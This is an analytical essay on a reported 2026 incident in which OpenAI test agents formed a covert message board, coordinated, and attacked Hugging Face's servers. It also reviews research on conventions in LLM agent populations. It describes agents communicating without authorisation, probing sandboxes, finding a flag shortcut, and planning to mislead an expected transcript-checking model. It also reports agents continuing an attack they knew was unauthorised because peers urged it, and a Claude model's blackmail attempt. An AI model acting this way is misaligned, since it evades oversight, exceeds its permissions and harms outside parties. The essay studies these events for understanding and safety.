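About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Models were supposed to collaborate through an official tool that lets them start a small number of subagents and delegate work to them. OpenAI found that in rare cases during training, agents without this tool improvised their own channel, and that training then reinforced the habit. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. In Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Hugging Face's chief executive said he was "not so surprised", because the whole industry is building agents that collaborate.

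The second cause was that agents received tasks they could not do. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved. This is some of the best causal evidence in the case, because the agents did not choose their tasks, and similar agents in the same setting behaved very differently depending on which task they got.

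The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, which is higher than OpenAI's figure. They count tasks that can't be solved through the intended weakness, whereas OpenAI counted tasks that no model had ever answered correctly. The figures may differ because models used another route to answer some of the tasks that the developers count as impossible.

Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer, but isolation was weak because all the sandboxes could reach the same software service, where agents could see traces of one another. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards in its commercial products to measure the most the models could do. It later ran models on ExploitGym again with the prompt and surrounding software of those products, and their tendency to break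 into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This result is preliminary, but it shows how much of the behaviour an engineer can remove without changing anything about the group.

The last cause was the agents' mistaken belief that a model would check how they had solved each task. Within four hours of the main board's first message, agents had confirmed a way to produce the right flag for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted it and passed. But their instructions ruled out such shortcuts, and the published paper about ExploitGym led them to expect that another model would read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents worked for days on ways to mislead the model they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of their search for information about how the check worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face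 incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that none of this improved their scores.

Together, these technical causes explain why agents broke the rules at all, and there is evidence that agents did not need a group to do so. On 8 May, four days before the first message on any board, a single agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to break out to the internet. The technical causes explain less about why 1,200 agents in contact achieved more than they would have separately.

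### Division of labour

Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached several of the group's milestones alone. The experiments on the scorer necessarily depended on the group, because an agent that has submitted its answer cannot use what it learns from submitting. Such an experiment is worthwhile only if another agent can read the result. This is a clear case of emergence that testing single agents would not have revealed.

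The division of labour was not clearly efficient. Agents duplicated work and overwrote each other's files. They built projects on bad guesses, and by 13 July they had found no general way past the check they imagined. The investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

The group may have lowered its members' scores. An agent that submitted the shortcut on the first night would have passed, but agents on the board warned newcomers not to even look at it. This resembles the phantom contact list in the AI Village, except that each ExploitGym agent's instructions supported the false belief, and the agent might have held it without hearing it from anyone.

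### Public goods

A working technique posted on the board fits the definition of a public good well, because all the agents can use it, whether or not they helped to provide it, and one agent's use does not diminish it. The investigators did not notice agents leaving the work to others (what economists call free-riding), which is the usual prediction for public goods. Agents did, however, prefer work that would also help with their own task.

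The concept is more useful for working out which agents would volunteer. Suppose an agent has a probability *p* of passing if it acts only in its own interest, and taking part in an experiment has a probability *r* of ruining that chance. Taking part then lowers its probability of passing by *p* × *r*. If *r* is 0.2, the drop is ten percentage points for an agent with *p* = 0.5, but only 0.4 of a point for an agent that estimates its own chance at 0.02.

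Many agents did estimate that their chances were about that low. They had already seen the flag obtained by the shortcut, which they called being "poisoned", and they expected the scorer to fail them whatever they did next. By their own estimates, the agents therefore gave up less in their sacrifices than it seems. This also suggests that volunteers should come mainly from agents that were poisoned or almost out of budget, which someone with the transcripts could check. The published report describes cases of both but doesn't give rates.

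The small sacrifice does not fully explain why the agents helped each other, because an agent that cared only about its own score would not give up even half a point for nothing. Patel suggested to Cotra on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the inclination to help may have come from training that rewarded agents jointly, so that one agent's success counted for the others too. This is a guess, but if it is right, it mostly resolves the puzzle about free-riding. Cotra replied that the altruism was not absolute. Agents tended to accept a loss when the benefit to the others was large and to decline when it was small.

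### Group identity

The best available figures suggest that loyalty to the group was a minor reason for agents to join the attack, even though they wrote about their "peers", the "swarm" and the "collective". The figures come from an analysis agent that tagged the reasons in the chains of thought of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
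|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these tags carefully. It is also unclear how much we can infer from such words. Cotra points out that the models first learned from human text, where they got concepts like sacrifice and the collective, so a model may use the language of loyalty without having the disposition that usually goes with it in people.

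There is better evidence that agents treated the board as an authority. The agent that wanted to email a researcher asked other agents for consent. Another agent noticed that the attack was outside its task and carried on anyway: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is closer to a norm than to an identity, because the agent took what its peers did as evidence of what was acceptable. OpenAI was looking for technical faults, but one of the four patterns it lists behind the incident is a relation between agents, "agents adopting goals from one another". The other three are cheating, persistence and unauthorised communication. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and another told it to go ahead, setting a six-minute deadline.

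The speed with which agents joined is harder to interpret. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved in the attack before one of them confirmed a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and over 90% were involved soon afterwards. The timing shows that the news influenced them. But most were copies of one model, and copies tend to react to the same news in the same way, whether or not they regard themselves as a group. To test whether conformity is needed to explain the increase, an experimenter could give isolated agents the same information in an unsigned note and count how many act on it. If nearly all do, the information on the board is enough to explain why so many joined.

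The most ordinary sociological cause involved OpenAI's staff. One team had seen the messages in May and on-call staff knew of the board in June, but OpenAI admits that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not see the significance of these signs. They fixed a security hole and restarted the tests. No fact about the models explains that. The company's remedies include clearer rules about who must be told of such signs and who can stop an evaluation.

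### Learned teamwork, or order that arose on the spot?

OpenAI came closest to an experiment on this question by accident, when it rebuilt the software service on 6 July. The rebuild deleted everything the first group had written but did not change what the models had learned. A new board appeared within a day of the restart, so the behaviour did not depend on that text. OpenAI also notes that it had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board existed.

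That suggests the teamwork was learned, but the new agents had access to the same service and faced the same kind of impossible task, so they might have come up with the idea without any relevant training. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also used the board, so the behavior wasn't limited to the research model. They would be a better comparison if outsiders knew how many of them OpenAI had launched and how many never joined.

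The agents clearly developed some of their conventions as they worked. On 9 July an agent set up a mailbox, a separate place on the board for messages addressed to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent invented the mailbox again to deal with clutter on the board, apparently without knowing of the first. The idea then spread. One agent examined another's mailbox and wrote that it would use "this new convention". The investigators' text search counted 19,504 messages in mailboxes by 13 July. Computer science and sociology both help explain this. The first two agents probably invented the same device because they were copies of the same model, but later agents adopted it because they saw others using it.

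Message signing is an even clearer case. On 13 July an agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began to attach cryptographic signatures so that readers could check who had written a message. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, though at least one reader trusted a signature without checking it. Software engineers have used such signatures for decades, and the models had surely read about them, but training could not supply the event in this group's own history that prompted agents to use them. Agents that found the board after 13 July also adopted the practice. It outlasted many of the agents that began it because it was written down where newcomers could read it.

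Cotra similarly argues that training reinforced some parts of the plan, such as using the software service as a message board and probing for ways out of a sandbox, but could not have reinforced the whole plan, because the agents never attacked Hugging Face in training. There was some precedent, however. OpenAI's timeline shows that in May, agents in training had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face logins to look for missing files and create repositories. This fell far short of breaking into the company's servers, but the July agents were not the first to turn to Hugging Face for help.

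A direct test would compare two versions of one model, one trained with the collaboration tool and one without, both given the same impossible tasks and access to an empty board. If both versions developed roles and conventions on the board, the tasks and the setting would be enough to explain them. If only the version trained with the tool did, training would be the main explanation. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July and locked away its weights, so the test will have to use another model.

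## The dispute over calling the agents a civilization

On 29 August 2026, three days after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, Patel retold the story for general readers. He described three secret "AI civilizations" that rose at OpenAI, each from the ashes of the last. He called the agent that opened the main message board the second civilization's Philip of Macedon, and the coordinator that took over from it Alexander the Great. He wrote that agents "became giddy with excitement" when they found the board, and that the hours they had already spent on impossible tasks had probably felt like a week of banging their heads against a wall.

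Objections came within a day. The argument that followed was mostly about how to explain what the agents had done, and therefore which words to use. Few people disputed the events themselves. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, found that people's employers were a poor guide to which side they took. At Google DeepMind, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted researchers to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide", while another philosopher there, Henry Shevlin, warned of "insufficient anthropomorphism". Shevlin wrote that anyone who thinks of these systems as mere tools will imagine them as more passive and more stupid than they are. OpenAI was divided too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, insists that the technology is a tool. A researcher there who posts as roon admits that some human comparisons are bad abstractions, but thinks that picturing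 "guys living in computers" will prepare people for the future better than avoiding such pictures altogether.

### Words for minds and words for groups

The best-known objection came from Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reprinted its core with approval (Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*). Seth objected to Patel's verbs one by one, writing that agents do not feel emotions, assume things, want things or figure things out, and that they cannot die because they were never alive. He thinks such language distracts from OpenAI's lax sandboxing and testing, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and fuels calls for AI rights.

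Patel did criticize OpenAI. He called AI training "kinda sloppy" and wrote that the company seemed to have "gotten lazy" about its scorer. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) argues that the words used to describe the agents do not change who is to blame, since OpenAI would also have been responsible if overenthusiastic interns had broken into Hugging Face.

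Some critics thought that the security faults left little else to explain. The investor Jared Kubin, whom Marcus quotes, pointed out that OpenAI had given thousands of agents permission to write to a shared directory, and that they "literally just wrote text files and directory names to a shared drive". This access explains how the agents could reach one another, but not what they wrote or why hundreds of them acted on it.

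Seth's alternative is that an agent simply follows its code, as water runs down a slope. But the code that runs an agent is a fairly simple loop, and the same loop runs whether the agent joins an attack or stays out of it. The difference must come from the model's weights and the text it receives, so predicting what an agent will do requires knowing about both.

Seth's argument is stronger on whether the agents had experiences. Months before the attack, Seth (2026) had argued in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. If that is right, no agent was ever excited, and Patel's week of frustration never happened. The agents could still have had a division of labour. Most of the words on Seth's list describe states of mind, and he dismissed "civilisation" only in passing, as hubris. Words such as "role", "leader" and "convention"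 describe who does what with whom, and biologists use several of them for insects.

Ananthaswamy (2026), in *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack*, therefore sets the wording aside and asks whether interaction made possible something that single agents probably could not have done. His example is a group of African termites that are a few millimetres long and build nests six or seven metres high. Researchers can study how the colony builds without deciding what a termite feels. He also describes research from 2025 showing that a group of simple agents, such as bees that imitate one another, is mathematically equivalent to one large agent learning from many environments at once. In such a case, the choice between "group" and "individual" is a matter of convenience, but nobody has proved a similar equivalence for agents that run on language models.

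"Civilization" is a poor word even for a group of agents. The second of Patel's civilizations lasted about five days and existed entirely on computers that others owned and could switch off. The label was compelling because people could understand it, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026), but ancient civilizations are best known for conquering. The word therefore suggests that the agents will try to conquer, and nothing in the record supports that prediction.

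Correcting people's vocabulary may do little to change how they see the agents, if a hypothesis by the education researcher Sheila Macrine is right. During human evolution, only living bodies with something to lose could talk fluently and respond to what others said. In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) suggests that the brain still treats fluent, responsive language as a sign of such a body. She predicts that people will react to this language whatever they believe about the system producing it, and she favors redesigning interfaces over educating users. Her paper does not test the hypothesis. If she is right, readers of the agents' logs will have a strong impression of persons at work whether or not there are any, so the impression is not evidence that there are.

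### What the comparison with people predicts

Goedecke makes the most practical case for human terms, arguing that they predict behaviour better. He lists four things that happened among the agents: some gave up their own chances for the group, some worked on tasks that brought them no immediate benefit, a hierarchy of planners and executors appeared, and some argued or refused to cooperate. He argues that anyone who expects agents to be broadly like people would predict all four, whereas thinking of them as ordinary programs requires a new theory for each.

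He does not think this requires any claim about inner life. When the chess program Stockfish makes a move, people say it is trying to protect its king, which is a more useful explanation than saying it is multiplying numbers. They also say that Amazon wants something, although a company has no feelings, and that Hamlet wants justice, although Hamlet is words on a page. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a thing as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so helps make sense of what it does.

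The list is weak because Goedecke drew it up afterwards and included both sacrifice and refusal, so it fits either outcome and predicts neither. He does point to a 2009 essay that arguably anticipated coordinated, self-sacrificing agents, and to sceptics who were still making fun of the idea of working agents in April 2025. But he concedes in a footnote that someone can be wrong about what agents can do without being wrong about how human they are.

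The comparison with people is also wrong in some respects. The investigators noticed none of the free-riding that economists expect of people. None of the agents told management about the forbidden message board, but if 1,200 people had joined it, somebody probably would have. Both facts are easier to explain by what OpenAI trained the model to do and by most of the agents being copies of that model.

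Human terms are better at explaining how the agents responded to the imaginary check on how they had solved their tasks. A commenter on Cal Newport's blog post about the attack observed that the agents would not have done many of the things they did if they had not "believed" in the check. An experimenter could test this prediction by changing what agents read about the scorer without changing the scorer itself. A technical account can make the same prediction by tracing how one sentence in the benchmark's paper affected the model's output. But an agent might also have heard of the check from another agent, or inferred that there must be one. The word "believe" covers all three cases and implies that the agent should behave in much the same way in each. If it does, the word is useful whether or not the agent is conscious.

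Still, this argument supports treating one agent as having beliefs. A sociological description must also predict that agents with the same beliefs will act differently depending on who else is there.

### Tribes, ranks and leaders

Michael Morris, a psychologist who studies how groups form norms and trust, thinks the OpenAI agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) uses "swarm" more narrowly than most people in AI, to mean a group such as a flock of birds, in which each member responds only to its neighbours, without leaders or a shared script. He argues that in human evolution, people first imitated their peers, which produced norms. Then they began to emulate members with prestige, which produced shared ideals and personal sacrifice. Finally they came to value the ways of the past, which produced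 institutions that outlast their members. Morris sees the agents' commands HOLD, VETO and STOP as norms, their risky experiments as sacrifice, and the signatures they adopted against impersonation as an institution. He is struck that these appeared "in the same steps" as in people.

The order is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group that began two days ago has no past to be loyal to and must copy before it can preserve anything. Morris's distinction between swarms and tribes is more informative. He writes that a swarm will follow a few compromised members off a cliff. By that standard the agents were at least partly a swarm, since they spent days on a mistaken theory about the scorer, and an accidental impersonation set off an action nobody wanted. Human tribes have followed false theories too, though, so the standard may not separate the two very well. Morris's claim about prestige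 would be easy to test by posting the same assignment under a well-known coordinator's name and under a newcomer's, then counting how many agents accept each.

In *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA*, Policy Tensor (2026) instead asks why some of these agents came to lead and others to follow, even though most ran the same model. It argues that training explains why they were persistent and collaborative, but that no one could have predicted the main coordinator's role from its training, because other agents with the same task had the same training. It concludes that the agents' ranks must have come from the group's history, in which earlier agents' work shaped what later agents could do.

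Policy Tensor is right about the individual agent but wrong if the point is meant to cover the role of coordinator. Suppose fifty identical agents read one board, and each has a 10% chance of proposing a plan for everybody in the first hour. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%. If the others tend to join the first plan they see instead of writing their own, one agent will coordinate and the rest will follow, although all fifty have the same weights. Someone who knew the model and the board could predict that a coordinator would appear but not which agent it would be. The actual coordinator was also easier to explain than a random winner would be, because OpenAI had given it a much larger budget than the agent it succeeded.

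The tendency to join an existing plan is a property of the model, and a developer could train it to be stronger or weaker. But explaining why two copies of one model did different jobs requires facts about each agent's position, namely its arrival time and budget.

### Familiar stories about swarms

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) wanted to bring the discussion back to engineering. He pointed out that when an agent's loop runs for a long time, the prompt can become cluttered enough to confuse the model. The usual solution is for the program to hand one step to a second loop, which starts with a clean prompt and returns only its result. A "swarm" is many such loops, so Newport thought "prompt management strategy" would be a better name for it.

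On 1 September Newport added a correction. He had described how popular coding products work, but in the July attack OpenAI had been running a great many separate loops that were not helpers of one another. This mattered to the dispute because an engineer writes the hierarchy of main loop and helpers into a coding product, where anyone can read it, but nobody had written one for the agents on the message board. Newport noted that the agents' messages might still have been somewhat predictable, because OpenAI had tuned the model towards cooperation. One of his readers went further and denied that the collaboration was emergent at all. Another replied that delegating work to one's own subagents differs from getting hundreds of agents with separate tasks, and no manager, to organise themselves. That reply seems right, at least until someone shows how far the training carries over from the first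 case to the second.

Newport also distrusts the agents' written reasoning, which is the most quotable evidence. He cites studies in which models gave plausible reasons that had little to do with how they had reached their answers. Other studies have found that a model is more likely to produce stories of AI running amok when its prompt mentions that it is an AI. He concludes that quoting selected lines as signs of a single malicious entity "borders on research malpractice". His warning is fair for lines like "We've found other agents!", but it does not apply to the counts of messages, assignments and files, which do not depend on the model's stated reasons.

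An AI-assisted article in Venkatesh Rao's newsletter Contraptions describes a mistake that both Patel and his critics can make. It compares the mistake to the daydreams of James Thurber's character Walter Mitty, who passes a hospital and imagines himself as a great surgeon. In each daydream, something real reminds Mitty of a familiar kind of story, and he adds details from that story without evidence. Patel saw real coordination and added emperors, loyalty and death. Newport's first version fits the pattern too, although the article does not mention it. He saw the word "swarm" and added a main loop with helpers.

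The agents similarly built their theory of the scorer on a real passage in the benchmark's paper. Unlike Mitty, they could act on that theory before anything corrected it.

Contraptions proposes testing whether an agent's narration matters by changing only the narration and seeing whether the agent's later actions change. If they stay the same when the narration is replaced with a phrase such as "working on it", the original wording made no difference. Narration can also affect what an agent does and still be false. In Isaac Asimov's story *Reason*, for example, a robot runs a power station perfectly in order to serve a god that does not exist. Similarly, words like "collective" and "sacrifice" might help agents share out computing time even if nothing like solidarity exists among them.

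The article treats one episode as powerful evidence that narration affected behaviour. An agent that had recognised the attack as unauthorised received a message reading GO, wrote "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" and carried on. The message probably mattered, but the episode doesn't show that the agent's own sentence did, because the sentence may only have recorded a change that the message had already caused. Testing the sentence's effect would require keeping the message, deleting the sentence and rerunning the agent from that point.

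### Models that replay human culture

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, think that social science is necessary but that most people in this argument have applied it to the wrong society. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute published two months before the attack, they call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare the models to libraries and languages, which store what people have worked out, and to markets and bureaucracies, which organise relations among people who never meet. In an earlier article, Farrell and colleagues write that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model learned from.

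On this account, these technologies all replace something complicated with a simplified version that people can use. Simplification discards information, and some people gain from what it discards. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a higher grade, and the farmers who had sold them the good grain lost out. Farrell and Shalizi want researchers to ask what AI leaves out, too, and who benefits. Researchers who took this approach to the July attack would presumably focus more on OpenAI, Hugging Face and the writers of the training text than on ranks among the agents.

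After the attack, Shalizi and Farrell (2026) turned to agents directly in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They start with illiterate singers whom two scholars recorded in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers could perform epics for hours without having memorised them. They recombined stock characters, phrases and situations as they sang, so no two performances were the same. A language model similarly compresses a vast amount of writing into patterns it can recombine. The software around an agent then turns parts of the story into commands, and the results of those commands become the next part of the story. In *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*, Farrell (2026) calls the result "a kind of condensate of human culture", as an alternative to calling it an individual intelligence or a parrot.

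Farrell credits the idea that models are playing roles to Murray Shanahan and colleagues. A model may choose its next action by working out what a helpful assistant would do in a similar story, and may switch to another role. When a Claude model tried to blackmail people in pursuit of its goals, Anthropic traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. Shalizi and Farrell likewise say the GO message pushed the agent "onto a different narrative track". But the agent wrote that authorisation had arrived, which fits simple obedience at least as well. If the message worked because of its drama, a dull note giving the same permission should persuade fewer agents. If it worked because of its authority, the wording should make little difference, and a message from a stranger should persuade fewer agents than one from a known coordinator.

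In 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that large models "simply sample and generate text and images" and are fundamentally different from intelligent agents. By late 2026, Shalizi and Farrell were explaining how such models solve major open problems in mathematics and break into other people's websites. They can no longer base the contrast with agents on what the models do, so they now base it on where the models' repertoire comes from. That is a weak basis, because people also get most of their repertoire from others, and a singer who recombines inherited phrases still decides what to sing.

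### If the agents learned it from people

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that the agents' social habits come largely from human writing, and each side uses this to support its own view. Goedecke says that anyone who thinks a parrot trained on human text would naturally act like a human already agrees with him. Newport discounts what the agents wrote because they were probably repeating well-worn tropes. Shalizi and Farrell conclude that research should focus on the culture behind the text.

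The agents' training data included descriptions of human groups, which favours the technical explanation of where their habits came from. This also weakens Morris's comparison with human evolution. If agents learned about norms, leaders and institutions from this data, the reappearance of these on a message board is not a second, independent case of a society inventing them. But the same fact makes research on human groups more useful for guessing what agents will do.

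However, what agents learned from text cannot explain the differences among them. The copies of OpenAI's research model had all learned from the same text, yet one handed out hundreds of assignments, others accepted them, and others ignored requests to pause. Explaining these differences requires facts about the agents' positions, such as who arrived first, who had budget left and who had read whose messages. Sociological explanations use facts of this kind.

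Contraptions suggests an experiment to test how much the learned stories contribute. Researchers would give agents a shared board but remove words like "peer" and "collective" from the messages, leaving the factual content intact. If the agents still divide the work and accept assignments, the tasks and the board are enough to produce the organisation. If they go back to working separately, they needed the human vocabulary to organise themselves. The newsletter also proposes repairing all of OpenAI's security faults, then giving a large population of agents hard, separate tasks and a safe place to leave messages. If the same organisation appears again, the newsletter would conclude that bad security explained how the agents escaped but not why they organised.

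## Agent populations that settle on a convention

The July attack would be hard to rerun with only one thing changed. Since 2024, though, mathematicians and physicists have run far simpler experiments in which they control the number of agents, which model the agents run and who meets whom. The agents have no tools, and on each turn they only read a short prompt and return one word or letter, so a researcher can repeat the same situation thousands of times. These experiments are the best evidence so far that a group can have effects of its own.

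### The naming game, round by round

Researchers devised the naming game in the 1990s to study how a population could develop a shared vocabulary with nobody in charge. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play it. The standard population was 24 copies of one model. In each round, software picked two agents at random and showed each the same ten letters, shuffled. Each agent chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. If not, both lost 50.

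Each agent's prompt lists its last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points. It instructs the agent to maximise its own score and doesn't mention the wider population. Agents earn nothing for agreement beyond their own pair.

Suppose the first pair of agents choose Q and M. Both lose points, and each will probably switch to the other's letter next time. If another pair both happen to choose M, each agent will almost certainly choose M again, although its next partner may have just succeeded with Q. For a while, several letters remain in use. Then one becomes slightly more common, so it appears in more agents' memories, more agents choose it, and it succeeds more often.

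With each of the four models the team tested, all the agents ended up using the same letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3 reached agreement within 15 population rounds, with each agent playing once or twice per round on average. The older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. The success rate rose much as it does in the classic game. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) notes that the classic game is simple enough for physicists to solve exactly.

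### A bias that appears at the third encounter

Groups settled on some of the ten letters far more often than others, though each would be chosen about a tenth of the time if all were equally good. The favourites differed between models. Individual agents' preferences partly explain this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A first, and the group always settled on A.

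Groups of agents favoured some conventions even when the researchers could detect no preference in single agents. The researchers traced how this happens in a game with two letters, Q and M. With an empty memory, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. Averaged over the most likely memories, the chance of choosing M was 48.7% at the second encounter and 56.3% at the third.

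The model reacts differently to memories that are mirror images of each other. An agent that played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. When the letters were swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Because of small asymmetries like this, agents meet M slightly more often, succeed with it more often and finally settle on it. The researchers call M the "strong" convention and Q the "weak" one.

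This is collective bias, a case of emergence. However, the single agents that showed no preference had empty memories. If an experimenter had given a single agent an invented history of two failed encounters, they would have found the asymmetry without a group.

### How many committed agents overturn a convention

Once a group has agreed, nothing in the game gives an agent a reason to change. To test how stable the agreement is, Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter. The whole group switched to that letter when these committed agents made up more than a certain share of the group, but a smaller share only created a mixed state.

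That share, the critical mass, ranged from 2% to 67%. Experiments with people have found about 25%, and theoretical models give 10% to 40%. The strong convention takes more committed agents to overturn than the weak one, and Llama 3.1 groups that started on the weak letter abandoned it with no committed agents. The two extremes are not a clean comparison between models, because group size and memory also differed. The 2% was a single agent in a group of 48 Llama 3 agents, which remembered three encounters instead of five. The 67% was 16 of 24 Llama 2 agents, which is a majority of the group.

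*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, compared how large a committed minority must be to tip a population in each direction between two conventions. For one pair of words, 3% of a DeepSeek population was enough to tip it one way, but tipping it back took more than 63%. A group's resistance to a committed minority therefore depends on which convention the group holds and which one the minority promotes. The critical mass also changed with population size before levelling off.

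### Did the models simply know the game?

The sociologist Christopher Barrie and his colleague Petter Törnberg argued in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that this behaviour may not be spontaneous, because the models' training data probably includes the scientific literature on such games. They showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the rules reminded them of. Most identified a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice is a good strategy, and many predicted that the players would converge. Agents that seem to develop a convention may therefore be reproducing what their training data contained about conventions. Barrie and Törnberg also objected that the simulation keeps the last matching word in play, which by itself makes later matches more likely.

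The original team's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) reports that when models were asked whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population, they always answered one opponent. For two players, the best policy after a success is to stick with the same letter forever. But if all 24 agents did that, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree. An agent also cannot work out which letter will win by recalling the game from training data, and such recall does not explain why Llama 3.1 abandons a letter on which everyone already agrees.

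The reply succeeds for collective bias and critical mass. It is less effective for agreement itself, because the prompt rewards matching, and a model could match to earn the reward whether or not it was trained on the literature. Barrie and Törnberg themselves mention the human parallel that economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

### From two agents to a million

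The 2025 experiments compared single agents with groups of about the same size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) varied the group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, which *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in August 2026. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, from the Qwen family) and eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", that an earlier benchmark had used to detect stereotypes.

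Running a language model for every move would have been too expensive, so the researchers simulated most of the agents without one. When there are two words to choose from, an agent that remembers up to five encounters can have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers gave the model each of these memories, recorded the probability that it would choose each word, and had the simulated agents choose words according to those probabilities. In smaller groups, this gave nearly the same results as running the real models. According to a press release by Quadir for City St George's, University of London, the simulated populations ranged from two agents to a million.

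In groups of 24 agents, interaction sometimes amplified a preference that single agents already had and sometimes produced one where they had none. In a few cases it reversed the preference, so that the group settled on the word its members initially chose less often. The outcome also depended heavily on the model. For the pair "her" and "his", agents of all four models began with nearly identical preferences, yet Qwen and Phi groups tended to settle on "her" and GPT and Llama groups on "his".

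Larger groups were more predictable. Single GPT-4o agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups settled on "African" in 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of runs at four increasing population sizes. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for one pair of words with Llama, to around 10,000, for another pair with Qwen. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", and only groups of at least six reversed this preference. The exceptions were two pairs of words on which large Llama populations never agreed, "old" and "young", and "less" and "more".

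Group size matters mostly because early chance events determine what a small group does but cancel out in a large one, where the slight asymmetry determines the outcome. As a rough illustration, suppose each agent independently chooses M with a probability of 56.3%, the figure from the third encounter above. In a group of 24, M has an outright majority only about two times in three, and when it doesn't, the feedback may carry the group to Q. In a group of 1,000, M is almost certain to have a majority.

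Flint and colleagues also derived the outcome for an infinitely large population. Let *x*ₖ be the share of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting one in state *j*. Then

d*x*ₖ/dt = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

The first term counts agents leaving state *k* and the second counts those entering it. The probabilities *P* come from the table of the model's choices. The product *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ describes how the group mixes, on the assumption that any agent is equally likely to meet any other.

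In the press release, Andrea Baronchelli, who led the work, sums it up with a physicists' motto, "more is different". Here it means that groups of different sizes can behave differently from one another and from a single agent, so testing one agent and one group of ten may miss what a group of 10,000 does. Researchers can still use the equation to calculate how the large group will behave.

### Changing who meets whom

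Most real agents do not meet partners at random. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reused the same tables of choices but gave the agents fixed neighbours. In the sparsest network, every agent had four neighbours. In other networks, a few agents, called hubs, had many more neighbours than the rest.

The networks differed only in which agents could meet. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs in every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, populations of 10,000 always settled on "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, 95% of these populations settled on "he", as did all populations of 100,000. In the other, the winner similarly changed from "tall" to "short".

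The network had more effect on speed and on resistance to committed agents. Sparse connections made agreement up to twelve times slower. In the network with the most prominent hubs, the median critical mass was 16% if the committed agents had random positions, 35% if they had the fewest connections and 3% if they were the hubs. Even a security team that fully understood the model could therefore be wrong about the critical mass by a factor of ten if it didn't know how the agents were connected.

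Replacing some of the agents with a different model can also change which convention the group settles on. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) ran naming games in mixed groups drawn from seven families of models, and the stronger model's convention took over. Larger models stuck more firmly to the majority in their memory, so within a family, a model's influence on the group increased with its size.

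### The pull of the majority

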